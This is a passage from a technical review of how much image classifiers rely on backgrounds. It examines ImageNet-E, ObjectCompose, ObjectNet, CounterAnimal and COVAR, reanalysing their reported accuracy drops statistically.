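Another way to avoid visible pasting is to generate the new surroundings with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. In *ImageNet-E*, Li and colleagues question whether ImageNet-9's measurements are precise, because its images contain obvious artifacts. They add noise to a photograph and remove it step by step, steering the background toward simpler or more complex textures. At every step they put the original object back, with a matching amount of noise, so the background develops around it.

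*ImageNet-E* uses the Fréchet inception distance to show that its images look more natural. This metric compares the statistics of two sets of images as a neural network represents them, and lower values mean greater similarity. Measured against ImageNet, *ImageNet-E* with random backgrounds scored 15.57 and ImageNet-9 scored 34.99. The difference can't be attributed to editing alone, because *ImageNet-E* has 373 animal classes and ImageNet-9 has a different mix of classes. Images in which the researchers changed the object's size give a better comparison. Simple pasting scored 50.64 and their method scored 32.59, so blending with a diffusion model brought the images closer to real ones.

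To control for the generator's effect, they also added noise and removed it again without steering the background. This lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.97 points, compared with 13.34 points on random backgrounds. Averaged over the 14 ordinary ImageNet classifiers in their main results, the losses were 1.3 and 11.2 points, so the loss from unsteered editing was about a ninth of the loss on random backgrounds.

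Li and colleagues call the accuracy loss in the control negligible, which is reasonable for most of these models but less so for CLIP. Without further training on ImageNet, CLIP lost 4.88 points in the control and 20.09 on random backgrounds. The control may also fail to reveal damage that appears only when the generator has to make larger changes. Even steering toward simpler backgrounds lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.30 points. A simpler background should make the object easier to find, so the drop suggests that steering either removed useful context or introduced faults.

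Their headline result is an average loss of 9.23 points on more complex backgrounds. This differs from what the BG-Gap measures, because the steering changes the texture of the surroundings but doesn't deliberately substitute a background typical of another class.

Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) designed *ObjectCompose* to give more control over what the new background shows. Their method automatically finds the object's outline and gives it to a diffusion model with a written description of the desired scene. The model then generates everything outside the outline. They criticise an earlier method, LANCE, because its edits often changed the object as well as the scene.

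Generated backgrounds can give the classifier clues that the test was supposed to remove, which is why Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks to fill holes. If the description names a goldfish, for example, the new background could contain a second goldfish or a bowl. The generator used in *ObjectCompose* also works on a compressed version of the picture, and converting the picture to and from it can alter fine details inside the object's outline.

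Malik and colleagues reduced some of these risks by selecting images strictly. They began with about 30,000 validation photographs that seven classifiers mostly got right. They removed those without a clear boundary between object and background, such as a "mountain tent" with mountains behind it, and then those with poor automatic outlines. This left 5,505 pictures from 582 classes.

Selecting easy photographs improves the edits but also affects the measured loss of accuracy. The classifiers were already right about most of the original photographs, so an edit could turn many right answers into wrong ones but very few wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy would probably fall somewhat even if the new backgrounds were no harder on average. The selection also leaves out small or partly hidden objects, for which context may matter more.

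The researchers also adjusted the generator to produce backgrounds that made a classifier fail, and reported an average drop in accuracy of 68.71%. The adjustment uses the classifier's errors to change the whole background, so it may add patterns that fool networks but mean nothing to people. A large drop on these images therefore doesn't show that an ordinary unfamiliar scene would lower accuracy as much.

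## What does ObjectNet show about backgrounds?

New photographs avoid the doubts that come with pasted and generated backgrounds. In 2019, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published *ObjectNet*, a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects, with the room, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random. Classifiers of the time did far worse on it than on ImageNet. Unfamiliar backgrounds are one likely reason, but the published numbers don't show how much of the difference is due to backgrounds.

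### How workers took the photographs

Barbu and colleagues hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of object. It described nearly all of them only in words, because a picture might have suggested what a typical chair or teapot looks like. The worker picked one they had at home or asked for ten more choices.

The app then told the worker which room to take the object to and how to photograph it. There were four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom), three viewpoints (from above, from the side and at 45 degrees) and 50 rotations. An animated box on the screen rotated to the required position, with labels for parts such as the front and top of a chair. The worker matched the object to the box, usually to within about 20 degrees.

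The researchers received 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. They rejected 23% of the submissions because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. They rejected about 10% because the photograph showed the wrong room or, rarely, a face or other private information, and 20% because it came from a workplace where many people would have used the same backgrounds. Some photographs had more than one of these problems.

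ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence, according to the copy on Hugging Face, forbids using the photographs to tune any model. The researchers also put a one-pixel red border around every picture, which lets anyone who finds the picture in a training collection recognise where it came from. Users must remove the border before testing.

### A random room is not a random background

The app assigned the room, but the workers chose the spot within it and were given no instructions about clutter. Someone asked to photograph a mug in the bedroom could put it on a bare windowsill or a crowded nightstand, or hold it up in front of a wall.

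The background can therefore still be a clue to the object. Barbu and colleagues note that people are more likely to hold some objects than others, and a hand counts as background under the definition used here. Objects also sometimes appear in the room where we would expect them. For example, about a quarter of the kettle photographs show a kettle in a kitchen.

The backgrounds are also less varied than in ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand set, where a fish may appear among leaves. Every ObjectNet photograph shows the inside of a home, so a classifier's heavy dependence on grass, water or sky might lower its accuracy on ObjectNet only slightly. The researchers also left out objects that are hard to move, such as beds, and those are often the ones most closely tied to one room.

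Random assignment removes most of the usual association between an object and a room, and every photograph has a label for its assigned room. Researchers can therefore compare accuracy across rooms without editing any pictures.

Comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet is much less informative about backgrounds, because rotation, viewpoint, camera, lighting and the individual objects all differ too. Some differences even make ObjectNet's images easier to classify, since its objects are mostly near the centre and rarely hidden.

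### The 40-to-45-point drop

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, dating from 2012 to 2018, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap showed no sign of closing. ResNet-152, a 152-layer network from 2016, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet.

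In a pilot study with seven people, human accuracy was around 95%. Most of the pictures that people consistently got wrong showed an unusual example of the object or a viewpoint that hid its shape. This score is not directly comparable with the 29%, because the volunteers had to say which objects were present in the scene, whereas a classifier's top-1 answer has to be the one object that the label names. A person who lists a desk, a lamp and a stapler can be right about a picture labelled "stapler", while a classifier that outputs "desk" is wrong.

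### How much of the drop comes from the room?

To explain the drop, Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across rooms, rotations and viewpoints. They report that accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that the three conditions together account for much of the drop, and that choosing only the favourable settings mostly restores the accuracy seen on ImageNet.

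The ObjectNet paper calculates these differences in a way that exaggerates them. For each class, it ranks the rooms from highest to lowest accuracy. It then averages the top room's accuracy over all the classes, even though the top room can differ between classes, and does the same for the other ranks. Ranking produces a difference even if the room has no effect, because some room will have the highest accuracy by chance. The paper doesn't account for this when it says that a network unaffected by these conditions would produce a fairly uniform result.

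Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, counted 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared classes, an average of 164 per class, or about 41 per class in each room. If a network recognises mugs 29% of the time in every room, it should get about 12 of the 41 right in each. But by chance it might get 15 right in the kitchen and 9 in the bathroom. Its accuracy would then be 37% in the kitchen and 22% in the bathroom, a 15-point difference that the rooms did not cause.

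More generally, the standard error of the accuracy in one room is

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071

or about 7 points. Among four independent measurements with the same true value, the highest exceeds the lowest by an average of about 2.06 standard errors, which here is about 15 points. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't remove this difference, because the ranking always puts the luckiest room first.

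The difference expected from chance alone is somewhat smaller once we account for differences between classes, because accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to zero. ResNet-152's accuracy was 60 to 80% on classes such as plungers and safety pins, and under 5% on others, such as plates. The paper gives only examples, but if we assume that accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across classes, the expected difference falls from about 15 points to 13.

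The table applies the same reasoning to all three conditions.

| Condition | Settings | Photographs per class and setting | Reported difference | Difference expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 4 | 41 | 15 | 13 to 15 |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 15 | 9 to 10 |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | 20 | Far more than 20 |

*Differences between the best and worst settings, in percentage points. The reported differences are from Barbu and colleagues; the last column is calculated from the number of photographs and ResNet-152's accuracy of 29%.*

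Chance could therefore produce nearly all of the reported difference between rooms, so the figure is compatible with the room having no effect. It is also compatible with a moderate effect, because real differences and chance combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A real difference of about 8 points would raise the total only from 13 points to 15. The evidence for an effect of viewpoint is better, because the 15 points reported for viewpoint clearly exceed what chance would produce.

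The calculation does not fit the figure for rotation. With only about three photographs per class and rotation, the best rotation would score 100% in most classes and the worst 0%, so ranking should have produced a difference much larger than 20 points. Barbu and colleagues may have grouped the rotations or left out the extremes. They say that uneven numbers of photographs affected the rotation results. Because of this mismatch, it is also somewhat uncertain exactly how they calculated the other two differences.

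Adding the three differences together also overstates how much of the 40-to-45-point drop they explain. They total 50 points, but ObjectNet's overall accuracy is an average over all the settings, so choosing the best ones would recover only the difference between the best and the average. If accuracy falls evenly from best to worst, that is about half of each difference, or 25 points in total. ResNet-152 would rise from 29% to about 54%, still 15 to 20 points below its accuracy on ImageNet. Even this assumes that the effects add up, which is hard to check with 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation and only about 164 photographs per class.

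A fairer analysis would use half the photographs to find the best and worst room for each class, then measure the difference between those rooms on the other half. A room that came first by luck would have no advantage on the other half. Karl Li used new photographs for the same reason in his study of hard background pairings. With 113 classes, the standard error of the average difference would be only about 1.3 points, so even a small effect of the room would be detectable.

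One could also decide in advance which room suits each object, such as the kitchen for a kettle, and compare accuracy there with accuracy in other rooms. This would come closer to testing whether classifiers need a familiar background. But even a reliable difference between rooms might be partly due to something else, such as poor light in bathrooms.

### What retraining adds

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the photographs.

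| Training photographs per class | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

*Top-1 accuracy of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet after retraining its last layer, from Barbu and colleagues.*

The ObjectNet paper considers these gains small. Training on eight pictures per class raised accuracy by 10 points, compared with about 37 in an earlier survey of 11 other datasets. The paper concludes that ObjectNet is difficult because of its random rooms, rotations and viewpoints, not because of other peculiarities of its photographs.

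The comparison with the earlier survey is not quite fair, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on the 113 shared classes in ImageNet. Such a network has less to gain from the first few examples than one learning the classes from scratch.

The low accuracy after retraining is only indirect evidence about backgrounds. Since the rooms are random, training the last layer on ObjectNet should teach it to give less weight to features of the room. But it can't supply features that the earlier layers don't compute, such as those needed to recognise a teapot from above. If the classifier's main problem were its reliance on the room, retraining might have helped more. The remaining 50% of errors therefore suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the appearance of the objects. However, 64 photographs per class may be too few for the layer to learn which features to ignore.

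### Cropping to the object

Borji argued that Barbu and colleagues had used the wrong kind of test. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, while those in ObjectNet often show several. A classifier may lose accuracy on ObjectNet because it has to choose among them, and correctly naming an object other than the labeled one counts as an error.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the labelled object in each of 18,574 ObjectNet photographs and ran six networks on only the contents of the boxes. Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. The gain was especially large for bananas, from 26.9% to 70.3%.

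Cropping gained only 10 to 15 points over the accuracies that Barbu and colleagues had published. Borji's networks scored lower than theirs on whole photographs, possibly because Barbu and colleagues averaged each network's answers over several altered copies of a picture, a common way to raise accuracy. The gain of 20 to 30 points is the better estimate of the effect of cropping, because it compares whole and cropped photographs using the same code. Borji estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to the best published result, accuracy would remain at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

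The gain from cropping may not come from removing the background, because cropping has at least two other effects. Classifiers resize every picture to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so an object that fills a small part of the photograph becomes much larger after cropping, and the network receives more detail. Cropping also removes other objects that the classifier might label instead. Either change could make a banana on a cluttered kitchen table easier to recognise, even if the table had never led the classifier to a wrong answer.

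On ImageNet, cropping has the opposite effect. Zhu, Xie and Yuille found that an ordinary AlexNet lost about 7 points of accuracy when given only the objects, and AlexNet is also one of the networks that gained accuracy from cropping on ObjectNet. We would expect this contrast if ImageNet backgrounds help the classifier and ObjectNet backgrounds don't, but also if the objects in ImageNet are already large and prominent, so that cropping does little to make them clearer.

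#### Separating the background from the size

A smaller experiment in Borji's 2021 paper gives some indication of which explanation matters more. He took 1,000 COCO photographs in ten classes, such as chairs, boats and cows, and trained three copies of an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. He trained one copy on whole photographs, another on the contents of boxes around the objects, and the last on cut-out objects on a dark background.

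Each copy was tested on 300 new pictures of its own kind. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole photographs, 78.0% on boxes and 80.3% on cut-outs. Going from the whole photograph to the box, which enlarges the object and removes most of the background, raised accuracy by 11.1 points. Removing the remaining background, about 42% of the box, added only 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance with 300 test pictures.

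Borji doesn't explicitly say whether the cut-outs were enlarged as much as the boxes. If they were, removing the nearby background seems to matter much less than cropping. But each network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture, so it could adapt to the presence or absence of a background. An ordinary ImageNet classifier might respond differently.

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) tested networks on ObjectPose, a dataset of objects in unusual positions, after replacing the background with plain grey without making the objects larger. Accuracy fell for most networks and rose only for the strongest, whereas cropping helped all six networks in Borji's experiment. The two experiments used different pictures and networks, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that much of the gain from cropping on ObjectNet comes from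 larger objects and less clutter.

#### Programs that find objects for themselves

Object detectors, programs that find objects in a picture and draw a box around each one, have also scored lower on ObjectNet, although one might expect them to do better than classifiers if whole scenes are the problem. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, took two detectors trained on COCO and tested them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. He used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects and penalises false detections. EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS scored 49.1 on COCO and 20.3 on ObjectNet.

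Small objects can't easily explain this result, because almost all the ObjectNet objects counted as large by COCO's definition. The difference is even greater for large objects alone, where EfficientDet scored 64.8 on COCO and 24.7 on ObjectNet.

However, Borji marked only one object in each ObjectNet photograph. If a detector correctly finds an unmarked bottle beside a marked mug, the bottle may be counted as a false detection. This would lower the scores on ObjectNet but not on COCO, where annotators marked many objects per picture. Part of the drop may therefore come from the unmarked objects. The rest could be due to viewpoint, rotation or background, which this test doesn't separate.

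### Training networks to ignore backgrounds

If backgrounds cause many of the errors on ObjectNet, training a network to ignore them should raise its accuracy there. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) tried this in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, using networks that learn mainly from unlabelled pictures.

These networks first learn to produce similar lists of features for two altered copies of the same picture, which may differ in cropping or colour. Since both copies usually show the same background, the network can learn to match them by their backgrounds and ignore the objects. The researchers then use ImageNet labels to train a last layer.

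Ryali and colleagues made this harder in three ways. They replaced the background of some copies with plain grey or with the background of another picture. MoCo-v2 also trains the network to give different pictures different features, so for this method they added pictures with the same background as one of the copies but something else in the object's place. A network that relied on the background would wrongly treat these as a match.

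Each of these changes raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 1.7 to 3.8 points. The largest gain, from 14.4% to 18.2%, came from adding the pictures with matching backgrounds to MoCo-v2.

Accuracy on ImageNet also rose, however, so the networks may have become better in general. One way to check is to compare the new training with an improvement that doesn't target backgrounds, such as the longer training Ryali and colleagues also gave their ordinary networks.

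| Method | Longer training: ImageNet | Longer training: ObjectNet | Background changes: ImageNet | Background changes: ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | +3.3 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| BYOL | +1.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| SwAV | +2.7 | +3.2 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

*Gains in accuracy over the same ordinary network, in percentage points, calculated from Ryali and colleagues. The last two columns use the background change that helped most on ObjectNet in the shorter training runs.*

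Longer training of MoCo-v2 raised accuracy by about as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, while changing the backgrounds raised it about twice as much on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. The other two methods show a similar pattern, so general improvement does not seem to explain all of the gains on ObjectNet. Roughly 1.5 to 2 points of those gains are probably specific to the changed backgrounds, although this estimate is based on only a few training runs.

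The results also suggest that backgrounds explain only a small part of ObjectNet's difficulty. For MoCo-v2, the same change in training reduced the BG-Gap on ImageNet-9 by about two thirds, from 11.1 points to 3.8, but the error rate on ObjectNet fell only from 85.6% to 81.8%. If the BG-Gap is a reasonable measure of how much a network relies on backgrounds, removing most of that reliance eliminated less than a twentieth of the errors on ObjectNet.

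A network with a small BG-Gap on ImageNet-9 might still rely on backgrounds such as kitchens and bedrooms. The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary classifiers, which learn from labels throughout. When Ryali and colleagues made the same kinds of changes in ordinary training, ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 76.4% to at most 76.6%.

### Scores since 2019

Scores on ObjectNet have since risen, and by 2025 the best models recognised most of its photographs. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained on 5.4 billion pictures with text from the web, and then on 22 million videos with captions. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with the written name of each class and picking the closest match, so they don't need labelled examples of the classes.

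| Model | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-C | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| SigLIP2-L/16 | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Perception Encoder L | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| Perception Encoder G | 88.2% | 79.0% |

*Top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet, from Bolya and colleagues.*

The largest Perception Encoder scores 88.2% on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, compared with 29% for ResNet-152. Its accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set is 85.4%, so the gap between the datasets has apparently closed, although the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Choosing among 113 class names is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000, which may also account for part of the improvement since ResNet-152.

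Bolya and colleagues point out that researchers usually report accuracy only on the 113 shared classes, which favours models that are especially good at ImageNet's classes. They also tested the models on all 313 classes. Perception Encoder G's lead over InternVL-C grew from 7.6 points to 11.8, and its lead over SigLIP2-g-opt grew from 0.2 to 0.9. The full set also separates the best models more clearly, since a lead of 0.2 points on about 18,600 photographs is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

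All five models in the table scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the full set. The full set gives a model more classes to confuse, some of them very similar, such as dish soap and detergent. The drop is not evidence that the models rely on backgrounds, since workers photographed all 313 classes in the same four kinds of room.

The improvements Bolya and colleagues describe don't specifically target backgrounds either. In one experiment, heavier random cropping, brightness and colour changes, and mirroring raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. Adding the videos to the largest model's training raised it by another 1.1 points. The videos may have helped because they show objects from many angles, but this is a guess. Higher scores could come from better recognition of unusual views, less reliance on backgrounds, or both.

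### What a high score implies

A high score limits how often a model can depend on seeing an object in its usual room. Suppose each object has one usual room, where a quarter of its photographs were taken. Perception Encoder G misclassified 11.8% of the photographs in the shared classes. Even if all those errors were in other rooms, it would have misclassified only about 16% of the photographs taken there. It would have recognised the object without its usual room in the other 84% or more. The same reasoning gives no useful limit for ResNet-152, which misclassified 71% of all the photographs.

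This limit applies only to rooms. The model may still have used other parts of the background, such as a hand, a tabletop or a nearby object that the worker happened to include. A model with a high score might also be able to name an object from the background alone. For example, it could recognise a kettle on a bed and still answer "kettle" when shown an empty kitchen worktop.

A high ObjectNet score is also weak evidence that a model can handle backgrounds that strongly suggest another class. A bedroom is an unusual place for a kettle, but it may not suggest a particular wrong answer the way branches suggest a bird. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the model's errors came from naming something else in the room, misjudging the object's shape or relying on a misleading background.

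## Do unedited photographs with unusual backgrounds agree?

Another kind of test sorts unedited photographs by background and compares a classifier's accuracy on, for example, polar bears on snow and polar bears on grass. Editing artifacts can't explain a difference in accuracy between the two groups. But the groups show different bears, photographed at different times and places, so the background may not be the only thing that differs.

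### How CounterAnimal sorts its photographs

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built such a test, CounterAnimal, for CLIP models, which match photographs to written class names. They suspected that CLIP looked robust partly because earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models.

They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife photographs, for animals on the ImageNet class list and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They checked these by hand and deleted any that showed the wrong species or several kinds of animal, or in which the animal was mostly hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then assigned each background to one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky or "human", which includes animals held in a hand.

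The researchers chose which backgrounds to keep using a fairly small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, trained on a collection of web pictures called LAION-400M. They measured its accuracy for each animal on each background, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. If accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the animal. They put photographs with the background where accuracy was highest into an "easy" group and those with the background where it was lowest into a "hard" group. The groups cover 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

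The groups therefore reflect how well CLIP did on each background, not how common the background is. To check whether CLIP did better on the more common backgrounds, Wang and colleagues counted backgrounds among the top search results for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger web collection. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list and less common for seven. Arctic foxes, for example, appeared on grass (hard) slightly more often than on snow (easy).

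### Accuracy on easy and hard backgrounds

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose backgrounds) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captioned pictures | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
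| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

*Accuracy on CounterAnimal, averaged over the 45 animals, and drop in percentage points, from Wang and colleagues.*

All 28 CLIP models and all 15 ImageNet-trained models did worse on the hard group. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was not used to choose the backgrounds, was less accurate on the hard background for 43 of the 45 animals.

Some of the differences are large. The CLIP model used to choose the backgrounds recognised 88% of vultures in the sky and 42% of those in trees. It recognised 69% of water snakes in water and 1% of those on the ground.

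Two early chatbots that accept pictures, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, lost 8 and 10 points of accuracy when they chose among 20 similar class names. These drops are smaller than for most CLIP models, but the chatbots started from accuracies of only 48% and 40%.

### Did the selection favour ImageNet-trained models?

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained models are more robust than CLIP models to the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. However, they had picked backgrounds that lowered a CLIP model's accuracy, which could bias the comparison against CLIP models.

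That model's 30.2-point drop is too high, because the researchers used the same photographs to choose the backgrounds and to measure the drop. The drop fell to 23.5 points when they replaced their single description, "A photo of", with an average over 80 descriptions.

Leaving this model out doesn't fully answer the objection, since other CLIP models are trained on similar web pictures and may share its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which produced a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I.

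| Models | CounterAnimal (CLIP chose) | CounterAnimal-I (ResNet-50 chose) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, five versions | 14.4 to 20.9 | 14.6 to 20.5 |
| ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, four versions | 22.2 to 30.2 | 19.6 to 19.8 |
| ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| All 28 CLIP models | 6.6 to 30.2 | 9.4 to 21.0 |
| All 15 ImageNet-trained models | 7.7 to 20.3 | 12.7 to 27.7 |

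*Drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds, in percentage points, from Wang and colleagues.*

The ranking largely reverses on CounterAnimal-I. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than all five CLIP versions of the same network on CounterAnimal, but more than four of the five on CounterAnimal-I. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that models learn different associations from the two kinds of training data, and that a test for CLIP has to target the associations CLIP learned. That is a good reason to build CounterAnimal, but it means the dataset can't show whether CLIP or ImageNet-trained models rely less on backgrounds in general.

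Averaging the two drops is a crude way to even out the selection. On average, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 loses 14.2 points and the CLIP versions lose 14.5 to 20.7. A small advantage for ImageNet training may remain, but each dataset depends on the weaknesses of a single model.

The fairest estimates of the effect come from testing each family of models on backgrounds selected using a model from the other family. CLIP models lost 9.4 to 21.0 points on CounterAnimal-I, and ImageNet-trained models lost 7.7 to 20.3 points on CounterAnimal. Both families therefore do considerably worse on some backgrounds, even when those backgrounds were not selected to target them.

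### What else changes with the background

An animal's surroundings affect how it looks and how people photograph it. The hard background for flamingos is the sky, where they fly with outstretched wings and necks. The easy one is water, where they usually stand. A vulture in a tree has folded wings. A lizard in someone's hand is probably closer to the camera than one on the ground, and fingers may cover part of it. An animal against the sky may be little more than a silhouette.

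Arctic foxes and most ptarmigans are white in winter and brown or grey in summer, so even the animal's colour often differs between photographs on snow and on grass. The CLIP model that chose the backgrounds recognised 96% of ptarmigans on snow and 67% on grass. Camouflage should make a white bird harder to recognise on snow, so either the snow or the white plumage must more than make up for it, but the photographs don't show which.

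Wang and colleagues' manual selection limits some of these differences by excluding animals that are tiny or mostly hidden, but it doesn't match the two groups for pose, distance, lighting or coat. ObjectNet avoids much of this problem by assigning the room at random, which isn't possible with photographs of wild animals.

#### Removing the backgrounds

If the background causes the whole drop, removing it should make the two groups equally easy. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, using a program to outline every object in a picture. For each outline, they replaced everything outside it with grey, enlarged what was left and gave it to CLIP. They chose the outline for which CLIP gave the true class the highest probability as the one containing the animal.

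For CLIP ViT-L/14, removing the background reduced the difference between the groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half of it remained. Using the true class to pick the outline could have distorted this result, but a method that didn't use the true class left a similar difference of 8.8 points. For two other CLIP models, removing the background hardly changed the differences of about 10 and 6 points. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder to classify, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

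The 6.5 points that disappeared are only a rough estimate of the background's effect. Enlarging the animals also evened out differences in size, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to the background. On the other hand, imperfect outlines may have left some background in place. When the researchers used a less accurate outlining program, the difference fell only to 12.7 points.

They also tested AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an additional input, and the difference fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against a background effect, because AlphaCLIP's input still includes the background.

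#### Looking at the errors

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, examined which parts of each picture led CLIP to its wrong answers on CounterAnimal. Their method groups similar patches of a picture, hides one group at a time, and measures how much this weakens the match between the picture and the predicted class name. The paper calls an error background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the animal's outline.

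CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each group. They therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Confusion between similar-looking animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, made up about 60% of all errors.

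However, this method mainly detects cases in which the background overrides the animal. Suppose CLIP needs snow to tell a polar bear from other bears. On grass, it may rely only on the bear and output "brown bear". The method would count this as confusion between similar animals, although the missing snow caused the error. The audit is good evidence that backgrounds rarely override the animals in CounterAnimal, but it provides little evidence about how often CLIP needs a familiar background. It also found the opposite case, in which CLIP used the surrounding water to correctly identify a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams.

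### Choosing unusual settings in advance

CounterAnimal has a selection problem because a classifier's errors determine its groups. *FOCUS* (Kattakinda and Feizi, 2022) instead used search engines to look for objects in common and uncommon settings, such as a plane on water or a car in snowy weather. It collected about 21,000 photographs and labelled them by location, weather and time of day. ImageNet classifiers did worse in the uncommon settings.

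This result does not depend on picking backgrounds that fooled a particular model, and it covers vehicles as well as animals. But the objects and conditions differ between settings. A plane on water is often a seaplane with floats, snow can hide much of a car, and night photographs are darker. Some of these differences may matter more than in CounterAnimal, because weather and time of day change how the object looks as well as its surroundings.

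### Backgrounds that attract particular answers

Agarwal and colleagues created a benchmark, COVAR, to separate the effect of the background from the effects of the object's pose and size. Unlike CounterAnimal and FOCUS, COVAR consists of edited pictures. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object in the same 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 pictures.

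CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.8 points less accurate on these pictures than on the original photographs. The average drop exceeded 50 points for water ouzels, slugs and alligator lizards, but was close to zero for chimpanzees and warplanes. Backgrounds caused about 15.6% of the errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal.

The 23.8 points include any damage from editing, because the edited pictures were compared with unedited photographs. In the conference supplement, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people gave the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. Severe damage is therefore unlikely, but people may overlook changes that affect a classifier, such as those that lowered CLIP's score by about 5 points in the *ImageNet-E* control.

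The researchers also listed the classes that CLIP predicted most often in each setting.

| Background | Most frequent answers |
|---|---|
| Railway track | Locomotive, bullet train, freight car |
| Road | Zebra, trailer truck, street sign |
| Rocky shore | Water ouzel, hermit crab |
| Tropical forest | Chimpanzee, bulbul |
| Sky | Vulture, airship |
| Desert | Arabian camel |
| Swamp | Bullfrog |

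*Examples from Agarwal and colleagues, averaged over all objects.*

Most of these classes are among the 33 in COVAR, so some of the answers are correct. "Arabian camel" may top the list for deserts partly because the desert pictures include camels, which may be easier to recognise there. The answers "bullet train" and "freight car" are better evidence that a background makes certain answers more likely, because neither class is in the benchmark. In one example, CLIP correctly identified an African elephant beside a railway track, but answered "freight car" when the elephant was smaller.

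Further edits suggest how much uncontrolled differences between real photographs could affect accuracy. Shrinking the objects lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 from 52.2% to 25.0%, and showing them from a new viewpoint lowered it to 26.1%. These edits are more extreme than the typical difference between CounterAnimal's groups, and the generated pictures may have flaws. Still, the losses are large enough that moderate differences in size or pose could explain several percentage points of CounterAnimal's drop in accuracy.

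Shrinking the objects raised the share of errors caused by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%, while changing the viewpoint barely affected it. CLIP, like people, apparently relies more on the surroundings when the object is small.

### Comparison with composites

| Test | Pictures | Backgrounds compared | Models | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Composites | Same class and random class | Five ImageNet-trained | 6.0 to 13.6 |
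| Karl Li's pairings | Composites | Easiest and hardest pairing | 14 ImageNet-trained | 14.0 on average |
| Waterbirds | Composites | Usual and opposite habitat | One CLIP model | 8.6 and 18.2 |
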